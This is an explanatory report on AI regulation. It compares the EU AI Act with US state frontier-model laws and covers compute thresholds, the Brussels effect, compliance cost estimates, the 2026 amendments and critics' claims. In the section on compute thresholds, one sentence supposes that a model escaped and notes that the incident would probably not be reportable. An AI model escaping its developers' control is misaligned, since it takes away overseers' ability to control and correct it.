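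The EU sets out general duties in a published statute before a product goes on sale. For most products, the United States relies on lawsuits after harm occurs. For frontier models, it also relies on state disclosure laws and the discretion of the executive branch. The executive branch can act quickly, which matters if a model really can produce cyberweapons. The EU took more than three years to pass its statute, and its regulators have to build a case before they fine anyone.

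The disadvantage of discretion is that companies can't prepare for it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, but the administration later backed away from the idea. *Out of Control* opposed that plan but considers unexplained export controls worse, and expects them to make companies hold back new models. A drug company seeking FDA approval at least knows which trials it has to run. US export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, whereas a company can challenge a Commission decision at the EU's courts.

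EU law also gives regulators discretion, for example when the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. But the criteria are public, so a company can at least argue about how they apply.

The contrast between a single European market and differing US state laws is strongest for the CV-screening tool. After one conformity assessment, the Irish firm can sell it in all 27 member states, even if their works councils and discrimination laws differ. In the United States, the firm would face Colorado's notice requirements, California's rules on automated decisions, and an Illinois law that forbids employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination.

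State rules for frontier models are more alike, though they could still diverge. Illinois has enacted its law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in Illinois and New York. But Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points to a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. If five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will find it much harder to work out which laws apply.

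### Two compute thresholds

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters just crossed the EU's threshold with 17 trillion training tokens. If a developer increases both numbers by the same factor, it needs about 316 billion parameters and 54 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold:

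6 × (3.16 × 10^11) × (5.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

The American laws also have a revenue test, which the EU AI Act lacks. A European start-up with €100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's safety duties but has none under SB 53. Even if its model used more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter Californian duties until its revenue passed $500 million. For a small developer near the frontier, the revenue test is probably the biggest difference between the two sets of rules.

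The American threshold may already be too high to cover much of the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Most of those models are therefore probably not "frontier models" under the state laws. SB 53 would then not require Anthropic to publish a report on each of them, and if one escaped, the incident would probably not be reportable, however serious.

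Anthropic may still be covered by these laws. They apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, as National Law Review explains. Kaplan was speaking only of "most" released models, so some models could be larger. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If he is right about either model, Anthropic would be a frontier developer, though most of its duties would concern only the models above the threshold.

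State laws also count the computing power used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it. That probably makes little difference here, because according to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure already includes these stages. A regulator might still count differently if the company built a model in steps from an older one. Anthropic's figures are also no guide to how much computing power its competitors use.

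The EU's lower threshold still covers any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Many of Anthropic's models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but the company hasn't said how much less. If any fell below 10^25, the Commission would have to designate them individually to impose the safety duties.

California can respond through its Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Computing power meets both criteria fairly well, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold rather than abandon it.

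Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The federal framework tests hacking ability directly, so it could catch a dangerous model even if training it took little computing power. But a developer cannot check its own model against a classified test.

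### The Brussels effect

EU rules can affect companies and governments elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book.

In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires them to. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The market must be too large to abandon, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is legal in other countries too. They must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, it must be cheaper to make one version of the product than several.

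The de jure form occurs when other governments adopt similar laws. One reason is that exporters already following EU rules want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. Governments may also copy an EU law simply because its text is ready-made, as many did with the GDPR.

Whether a company makes one version for all markets depends on the kind of AI. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so changes to training data or safety testing are likely to reach users everywhere. The Irish firm's correction for career gaps would also help applicants in Denver if the firm sold the same model there. Other changes are easy to confine to Europe. A company can register a product only in the EU, turn off emotion recognition for European employers, or launch later there.

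*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the de facto effect would be particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. The Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so nobody can test the prediction yet. It is also hard to credit the Act with frontier developers' safety frameworks, because several American companies had published theirs before the EU's rules applied.

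American decisions can have global effects too. After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too heavily on particular models, Axios reported. The EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier that month to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

The de jure form has a mixed record, even inside the United States. Goodwin describes Colorado's short-lived 2024 law as modelled on the EU's risk levels. Brazil's bill is closer to the EU's law. It would ban some uses, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and give people rights to an explanation and human review. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

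South Korea combined elements of both models in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's act, it imposes special duties on "high-impact" uses, including hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content. But it has no list of banned practices, and its threshold for safety duties on large models is 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Such small fines suggest that South Korea adopted the EU's categories but wanted to put less pressure on companies.

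Japan went further from the EU model. Its 2025 law aims mainly to promote AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the law contains no fines.

Britain has chosen to wait before legislating on AI. In a 2023 white paper, the government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and asked them to follow five common principles. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' agreement, which is closer to the US government's voluntary review than to the AI Act.

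## What does compliance cost, and what did the 2026 amendments change?

Nobody yet knows what the AI Act costs companies, because its most expensive duties, those for high-risk systems, do not start until December 2027. Published estimates for one high-risk system run from about €10,000 to €400,000, and most derive from a single 2021 study. The range is wide mainly because some estimates leave out the cost of the quality management system, the written procedures that a provider must have for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

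### Two costs in one study

While drafting the Act, the Commission ordered a study from a team led by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates what five planned requirements would cost for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It lists the tasks the requirements would create, from filling in forms to correcting errors in data, and uses a cost model from Germany's Federal Statistical Office to estimate how long each would take. The tasks would take about 343 hours a year, which costs €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra data, security tests and a fifth of an employee's time would add €18,300, bringing the annual cost to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

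Companies would do some of this work without a law, because they want their products to work. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing good practice and growing experience would cut the average cost by 36% by 2025, to about €18,600. But most of the experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would add about €11,000 for the 343 hours alone. The estimate also leaves out lawyers and consultants.

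The quality management system is a separate, larger cost. For this cost, the researchers relied mostly on Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device.

| | Company with no quality system | Company upgrading an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading procedures | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
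| Information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | €65,100–97,650 |
| Writing documentation | €13,200–33,200 | €13,200–33,200 |
| Outside review of the product's documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total to set up** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| Each year afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The figures rest on one person's experience of medical devices, which is weak evidence for costs under a law that also covers hiring and credit scoring, although six of 11 workshop participants called them the most realistic. Most systems in Annex III do not need the outside audits that medical devices usually require. Without the audits and the outside review, the set-up cost for a company starting from nothing falls to between €124,900 and €224,900. That range is probably a better guide for the Irish firm with the CV-screening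 tool, which does its own conformity assessment.

The Commission's own impact assessment used much lower figures, with a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that follows normal business practice, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Commission staff left out the quality management system because they thought most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021), an independent review, therefore warns readers to treat the impact assessment and the CEPS study as two different sources. The staff's assumption seems reasonable for a maker of medical devices but is much less safe for a start-up, and Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have a quality management system.

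### Where the €31 billion came from

The most quoted figure comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law. Mueller also estimated that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. He took his inputs from the CEPS study, and the CEPS researchers objected within months.

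CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggested that Mueller had probably multiplied CEPS's 17% figure by all expected AI investment. The arithmetic fits, since CEPS's higher forecast of AI investment in the EU for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and companies already do part of the work. After correcting for both, the study's cost estimate for the same five years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

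The 10% is a guess. Mueller's best reply was that the dispute depends on how many systems count as high-risk. In appliedAI's sample of business systems, anywhere from 18% to 58% could have counted. With those shares, the study's calculation puts the cost of the requirements in 2025 at between €1.3 billion and €4.2 billion, instead of €0.7 billion. Even the top of that range is less than half of Mueller's figure for the year.

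CEPS also called the €400,000 figure too high, but this objection is weaker. Renda and colleagues had themselves estimated that a 100-person company without a quality management system would pay between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year, and Mueller reported the top of that range. But he wrongly applied it to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, when only the provider needs the quality management system. The French haulage company would pay far less than this for using the Irish firm's tool.

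### Why size matters

Fixed costs like these are a far greater burden for a small provider than for a large one. Suppose two firms each have a turnover of €150,000 per employee and spend €250,000 to set up a quality management system and bring one product through it.

| | Firm with 10 people | Firm with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €1.5 million | €1.5 billion |
| Set-up cost | €250,000 | €250,000 |
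| Share of turnover | 16.7% | 0.017% |

In reality a smaller firm would pay somewhat less. Renda and colleagues split most of the set-up costs into a fixed half and a half that rises with the number of staff, up to 100:

cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

For the firm with 10 people, the first-year cost, including maintenance, is then

- low estimate: €167,100 + €97,300 × 0.1 ≈ €177,000;
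- high estimate: €235,625 + €165,825 × 0.1 ≈ €252,000.

That is still 12% to 17% of its turnover. The formula doesn't cover the larger firm, but even if that firm paid 50 times the study's highest set-up cost, it would spend €16.5 million, or 1.1% of its turnover. It could also spread that cost over many products.

The largest fixed cost in the low estimate for the small firm, which has ten employees, is €62,400 a year for one full-time employee to run the system. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might stay out of regulated AI to avoid such costs. But the study's figures probably overstate what a small firm will pay under the current law, because the Act now lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. The savings will depend on what authorities accept as simplified.

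### What companies say they are spending

In November 2025 the European Commission still had "no reliable calculations" of the Act's cost to businesses, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied its proposal to amend the law. The Commission had surveyed members of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 replies.

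The survey gives some idea of spending on AI literacy, a duty that already applied. About 54% of those who answered said uncertainty about the duty had raised their costs, even though they had trained staff before it existed. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% at up to €50,000. These last two percentages correspond to only 13 and six companies out of 36, so they are weak evidence about companies in general. Still, the duty covered every organisation that used AI in its work, and even a few thousand euros is a lot for a firm that uses only low-risk AI, such as a spam filter.

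The only cost figures for high-risk systems are forecasts. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites the study, gives its figures as €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The certification figure is close to the CEPS estimate, but the annual figure is about four times as high. An industry association and an institute linked to an investment firm were behind the study, and the companies had reason to want lighter rules. But the companies also know their own wages better than a statistical office does, so the gap may partly reflect the low hourly rate in the CEPS study.

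### Why the high-risk rules could not start on time

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies needed harmonised standards and national authorities in place by then, but neither was ready.

According to the European Commission, following a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. The Commission first wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It later moved the deadline to the end of August, but the standards bodies missed that too. Adam Leon Smith blames the delays on the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, a timetable that was tight from the start, and slow progress towards consensus.

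Even a modest delay was serious because companies need time to apply a standard after it appears. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the interviews with the 23 organisations, expected most standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. That would have left less than a year to apply them, which the report called unrealistic for most companies, especially smaller ones.

Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities and set penalties, according to the Commission's staff document. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found slow progress on national authorities, standards and guidelines. A missing authority can keep a product off the market, because each country needs one to approve its notified bodies, which carry out outside checks. A manufacturer of surgical robots that needs such a check would have to wait,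 or pay for one in another country.

The missing standards would have been the bigger problem for the Irish firm. The Act requires it to check its training data for bias but does not specify a test. In August 2026 the firm would have had to choose one, probably with a lawyer's help, and justify the choice in its technical file. If a later standard required a different test, the firm might have had to either retest the tool and rewrite the file, or keep its own method and lose the presumption that it complies.

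In the AI Pact survey, 20% of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and another 27% expected them to be 20% to 50% higher. These percentages match three and four answers out of 15, or six and eight out of 30, so the size of the increase is very uncertain, though it is hard to doubt that costs would be higher. If the Irish firm's annual cost is €29,277 with standards, an 80% increase would bring it to about €52,700.

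### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply once standards or other guidance were available, or on a fixed final date if they were not. In March 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, backed the proposal's core aims, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

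Mondaq (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council expected to agree in late April but disagreed over the regulated products in Annex I. They reached a deal on 7 May, according to Toolmint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

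*Later dates.* The European Parliament and Council dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates instead. They delayed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. They also gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. A firm that wants to prepare in a new sandbox may therefore have only four months before the Annex III rules start.

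*Mid-sized firms.* A company that outgrew the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) used to lose all its concessions under the Act at once. The amendments extend several of them to small mid-caps, which can have a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick. These firms get lower maximum fines, simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management and priority access to sandboxes. The fully simplified quality management system, previously only for firms with fewer than ten employees, is now open to all SMEs but not to small mid-caps.

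Makers of machines with AI faced overlapping rules under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and will now deal mainly with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation. These must give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this properly, manufacturers will save more by avoiding duplicate procedures than by doing less safety work. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission can grant exemptions from individual requirements of the AI Act where the law covering the product protects people equally well. It must also request standards that cover both sets of rules.

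The Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty, under which companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it, and told governments to help.

The amendments gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and the powers of a national market surveillance authority over those systems. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose fines, including periodic ones. If a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will. The Commission argued that one regulator would be cheaper for providers than 27. That depends on the AI Office having enough staff, and the amendments call for adequate resources but don't provide a budget.

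### How much will the changes save?

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that a package of digital reforms, including changes to data protection, cookie banners and the reporting of cyberattacks, will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a higher total of €6.055 billion in the supporting documents. For the AI part of the package, eeNews Europe reports savings of €225 million a year from simpler documentation for small and mid-sized firms.

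These figures describe the proposal, and the final law gives companies less relief. It keeps an AI literacy duty and still requires providers to register systems they have exempted from the high-risk rules. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls the savings estimates for the package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and thinks other effects could outweigh the savings. It warns that several changes could create loopholes and new legal uncertainty, and that looser rules could help large foreign technology companies keep their hold on European markets.

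A full account would also include harm to the people the Act protects. The driver in the earlier example has to wait 16 months longer for her right to an explanation, which an estimate of business costs leaves out.

### Too little relief, or too much?

Many businesses wanted the amendments to go further. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* for 24 more months and for standards that use existing industry practice wherever possible. In the Commission's consultations before the proposal, companies also asked for more mutual recognition between the AI Act and other EU laws, and for easier use of sensitive personal data in training and testing AI. The amendments let more companies use such data to find and correct bias, but still only when "strictly necessary".

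Campaign groups and trade unions feared weaker protection. Consumer associations and others argued against a delay because companies might stop investing in compliance. The delay rewards companies that waited to comply. It also gives providers longer to launch systems under the exemption for existing products, so the effect on protection could last well beyond December 2027.

*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, separates administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards. Shorter forms and joint standards are mostly administrative simplification. The delay changes the safeguards, at least temporarily, because nobody has to meet the requirements during those months. Critics have a stronger case against the delay than against the help for mid-sized firms, which still have to meet the same basic requirements.

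### Does delay lower the cost?

The delay saves some money for a company that had not started preparing. If it would have hired one full-time person to run its quality management system, it saves 16 months of that salary, or about €83,200 in the CEPS study's prices. It still has to pay most of the set-up cost, but in a later year. A company that had already prepared for August 2026 cannot recover what it spent, and may have to pay again if the standards differ from its own methods.

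The larger potential saving comes from having standards to follow, and the amendments do not guarantee that these will be ready in time. Under the Commission's original plan, late standards would have postponed the rules until a final date. Now the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. The fixed date helps companies plan, but they may not learn what they have to do by then much sooner than before. For instance, the Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start.

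Delay also does little to help companies that are unsure whether the rules cover them. When the Commission asked small firms about their difficulties with the Act, 30% cited uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules, and 18% cited getting access to standards, guidance and other tools. Clear guidelines on which systems are high-risk could have helped the first group without a delay.

The delay will probably reduce costs if the main standards are ready by early 2027, because companies will then have most of a year to apply them. If the standards arrive that autumn, small providers will face much the same problem as in 2026. Legislators might then postpone the rules again, and companies that expect this have a good reason to put off preparing.

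## What do critics say the Act will do to European AI?

Critics say the AI Act will leave Europe further behind the United States in AI. Compliance costs are only part of their argument, because these costs hold back European AI only if they change what people do, such as leading a founder to move to California or an investor to choose an American start-up. The critics make six main claims about how the Act will change behaviour, and some could be true even if others are false.

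### Who the critics are

The most influential critic is Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president. His 2024 report on European competitiveness, written at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) repeats these figures in its case against precautionary rules. In September 2025 Draghi called the Act "a source of uncertainty", according to Kroet and Genovese (2025), and wanted the EU to pause the high-risk rules while it studied their drawbacks. He has no obvious commercial stake, though the Commission had asked him about competitiveness rather than rights.

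Companies have mostly made their case in open letters. More than 150 executives signed one in June 2023, as Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*. They included the heads of Siemens and Renault, three founders of Mistral, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and several venture capitalists. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Most of the lobbying against the Act had previously come from large American firms, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

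The signatories know their own businesses well, but lighter rules would save them money. Their letters are also not fully independent of the cost research. Mistral and the defence company Helsing took part in the interview study that produced the high cost forecasts, and people from both signed the 2023 letter. The head of appliedAI, which found many business systems hard to classify, signed it too. This overlap doesn't make the research wrong, but the letters support it less than they seem to.

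At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Nover, 2025). He also said the United States "cannot and will not accept" other governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, according to IAPP. The US government has its own interest in lighter EU rules, because they would help those companies. But if the Act mainly hurts small European firms, some American companies would gain from having fewer rivals.

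American criticism of the Act began before the second Trump administration. In 2021 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired a US government commission on AI, called the draft "a very big setback" for Europe (quoted in Bradford 2024). Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", gives the fullest reply to the critics in that paper, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She argues that other differences between Europe and America matter more than digital regulation.

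### Costs fall hardest on small firms

Draghi argues that often only large companies, many from outside the EU, can afford to comply with EU digital rules, and that young firms may avoid the EU altogether. Collison quotes the passage in *Draghi on Europe*.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's turnover, which puts Europe at a disadvantage if its AI companies are generally smaller than their foreign competitors. Bradford accepts that EU technology firms are often smaller than American ones, and that the GDPR may have strengthened the largest companies because such costs take a smaller share of their turnover.

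She replies with the Commission's argument that without common EU rules, there might be 27 different national laws. The strength of this argument depends on how many countries would have passed their own laws. In the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI law, most of the strictest state bills failed, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. If only three or four EU countries had passed laws, a small firm could have started by selling in the others. A firm that sells only in its home country gains little from common rules in any case.

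ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) argues that if a rule is too heavy for small firms, legislators should drop it for large ones as well. That doesn't follow, because a rule that costs a small firm a tenth of its turnover may cost a large one only a thousandth, which can be reasonable. A better argument against special treatment is that a biased hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant whether a large or a small company made it. But that is a reason to make compliance cheaper for small firms rather than drop the rule.

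### Uncertainty deters investors

*Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 letter signed by executives, warned that investors could withdraw their money from European AI. Those who signed the 2025 letter complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), said the signatories wanted legal certainty and did not question the need to regulate AI.

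Uncertainty about the law differs from the cost of complying with it. Suppose a start-up would be worth €50 million if the Act does not classify its product as high-risk and €40 million if it does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An investor who cares only about the average would value it at €45 million. Clear guidelines would raise or lower that value by €5 million, but the average across many such start-ups would stay the same. On these assumptions, uncertainty deters investors only if they dislike risk or can gain by waiting.

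Investors might plausibly fund American companies this year and look at European ones again once the guidelines are final. In that case, clear guidance should bring some of the money back, and further delay would keep it away longer. The 2025 letter asked for changes to the law during the two-year pause, so investors would have had to guess both what the final rules would be and how regulators would apply them.

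Bradford attributes Europe's shortage of risk capital mainly to causes that predate the Act. European start-ups can often raise initial funding but find later rounds much harder. European venture funding as a share of American funding is about half as large in the rounds that pay for rapid expansion as in earlier rounds. US pension funds became free to invest in start-ups in the late 1970s, and by some estimates the money going into venture capital rose tenfold within a few years. European pension funds face tighter limits, and European start-ups have relied more on banks, which tend to avoid risky ventures.

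This explains much of the funding gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the Act. An investor who can choose between a company in Paris and one in San Francisco may still count legal uncertainty against the one in Paris.

### Founders and researchers leave

In 2023 the executives also warned of "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad". The Act gives companies little reason to do this, because its duties depend mainly on where a company sells its product. If the Irish firm with the CV-screening tool moved to Texas and kept its German customers, it would keep the same duties and also need a representative in the EU. If it sold only to American employers, it could avoid nearly all of the Act's duties while staying in Ireland.

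A founder could still leave Europe because it seems hostile to AI, or because investors insist. Researchers might follow the jobs, even though the Act exempts scientific research. These effects would depend more on the Act's reputation than on its text.

Bradford gives several other reasons why ambitious people choose the United States. A 2018 study found that 55% of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder. A 2017 study by the investment firm Index Ventures found that American start-ups gave their employees about twice as large a share of stock options as European ones did. European founders complain about stock-option rules as well as regulation of their products. In 2019, 500 heads of European start-ups wrote to policymakers asking for better rules on stock options.

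Bankruptcy law also differs. Founders often invest their own money before outsiders will, and in several European countries a failed founder stays liable for old debts longer than in the United States. A comparison of the United States with ten European jurisdictions found that harsher personal bankruptcy laws discouraged people from starting risky businesses. But the evidence is mixed, since a study of a Finnish reform found no effect.

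### Companies keep products out of Europe

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek were among 49 people who signed another open letter. According to Pinsent Masons, they warned that developers would build and launch new generative AI elsewhere unless it became easier to train on European data. The signatories objected to how regulators applied data rules, and a product withheld for that reason is not evidence against the AI Act.

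Meta has a clear interest, because it wants to train models on its huge amount of data from European users. Companies may also threaten to withhold a product as a bargaining tactic. This is most useful before regulators have decided, so an actual launch date is better evidence than a warning.

A late launch may also harm some Europeans and help others. If an American developer kept its best model out of the EU, the French haulage company would lack a tool that its competitors abroad could use, but a European developer might win the company as a customer. Withheld products therefore support the claim that the rules harm European users of AI, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect on European developers.

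Bradford points out that many companies may prefer to build one product to EU standards and sell it everywhere. She also mentions the less visible risk that a developer might remove data that breaks EU rules and sell Europeans a weaker version. Launch dates alone would not reveal this.

### Rules on models handicap European developers

The 2023 letter was mostly about this claim. Parliament's draft at the time would have regulated foundation models regardless of their use. The signatories expected the companies developing these models to face disproportionate costs and legal risks. They thought countries with the most powerful language models would gain a decisive advantage, and feared a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and America.

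Even so, the letter's signatories accepted quite a lot of regulation, and wanted compulsory safety testing before release, labels on AI-generated content, and a duty of care for developers. They mainly objected to putting detailed requirements in a statute while the technology was changing so fast. They asked for broad principles, with an expert EU body to apply and update them. The final Act partly follows this approach, since its duties for model providers are short and the Code of Practice contains most of the detail. The letter is therefore weaker evidence against the current law than against the draft.

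The Act's rules for AI models apply equally to a French and a Californian company if both sell in the EU, so any disadvantage for the French company must come from differences between the two. A Californian developer can launch at home first and use the income to pay for compliance in Europe. A French developer whose first customers are European has to comply from the start, probably with less revenue.

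Mistral has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and it joined the call for a two-year pause in July 2025. But it then signed the Code of Practice, which covers the same duties. This suggests that Mistral could tolerate the rules, though it doesn't show that complying with them was cheap.

The American lead also predates the Act's duties for model providers, which took effect almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act cannot have caused that lead, but it could still make catching up harder for European developers.

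### Overlapping laws make the other problems worse

Draghi's report also criticised unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). In July 2025, Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, called the AI Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind" (BusinessToday, *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation*, 2025). He also objected to contradictions between EU laws on AI and data, and called the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models.

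Busch, the head of Siemens, thought European companies were short of usable data rather than computing power. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that Christian Klein, the head of SAP, warned in the same interview against simply copying the American approach. Siemens has a particular interest in the Data Act, which gives customers rights over the data that their connected machines produce. According to Barks, Busch refused to sign a letter asking for the AI rules to be postponed because he thought the letter did not go far enough.

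The Irish firm's bias test shows how overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR can cause problems. The AI Act lets the firm use data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts, only when this is "strictly necessary". If the data protection authority interprets those words more narrowly than the authority enforcing the AI Act, it could object to a test that the other authority accepts.

Each new law could conflict with any existing one, so the number of possible conflicts rises faster than the number of laws. The AI Act and the ten other EU instruments that may apply to an AI agent make 55 pairs. Most of these pairs will never conflict, but a company may still need a lawyer to find the few that do.

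In 2026, shortly before the deal on the amendments, the heads of Siemens, SAP, Mistral and four other companies called for simpler rules for industrial AI, without duplicate procedures. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, opposed giving each type of product its own AI rules because it feared a regulatory gap and a new patchwork of rules, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Its members earn money from product testing, so they have an interest in the outcome too. Both concerns are reasonable, because separate product rules can remove duplicate work for a machine maker but create more work for a software firm that supplies several industries.

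Bradford's point about 27 national laws doesn't address this criticism, because the GDPR, the Data Act and the AI Act are all EU laws. The reply to this claim is the weakest of the six. The cost of the overlaps is still unknown.

### Does something else explain the gap?

Part of Bradford's general argument is that Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when the EU had few digital regulations. Its 2000 directive on online commerce protected platforms from a general duty to monitor their users, much as American law did. Still, no European company of similar importance appeared. Bradford also notes that EU rules have mostly targeted large American firms, which kept innovating anyway.

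She considers the incomplete single market more important. A European start-up that expands abroad has to deal with new languages, tax procedures and consumer laws. In 2015, cross-border sales accounted for only 4% of digital services used in the EU. Health records may also have different formats in each country, which makes expansion expensive for a company selling AI to hospitals, even if the rules on AI are identical.

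Bradford disputes legal scholar Anupam Chander's older argument that American internet companies benefited from weak privacy rules and limited liability for what their users posted. Europe already had a data protection directive in 1995, so its internet companies did not start out unregulated, but Bradford notes that the directive was less protective than the GDPR.

Bradford's timing argument shows that a large gap can open without heavy regulation, but it doesn't rule out that heavier regulation affects the gap. The success of the American giants is also weak evidence about small European firms, because the giants can most easily afford to comply. Bradford wrote before the Act applied and thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about AI rules.

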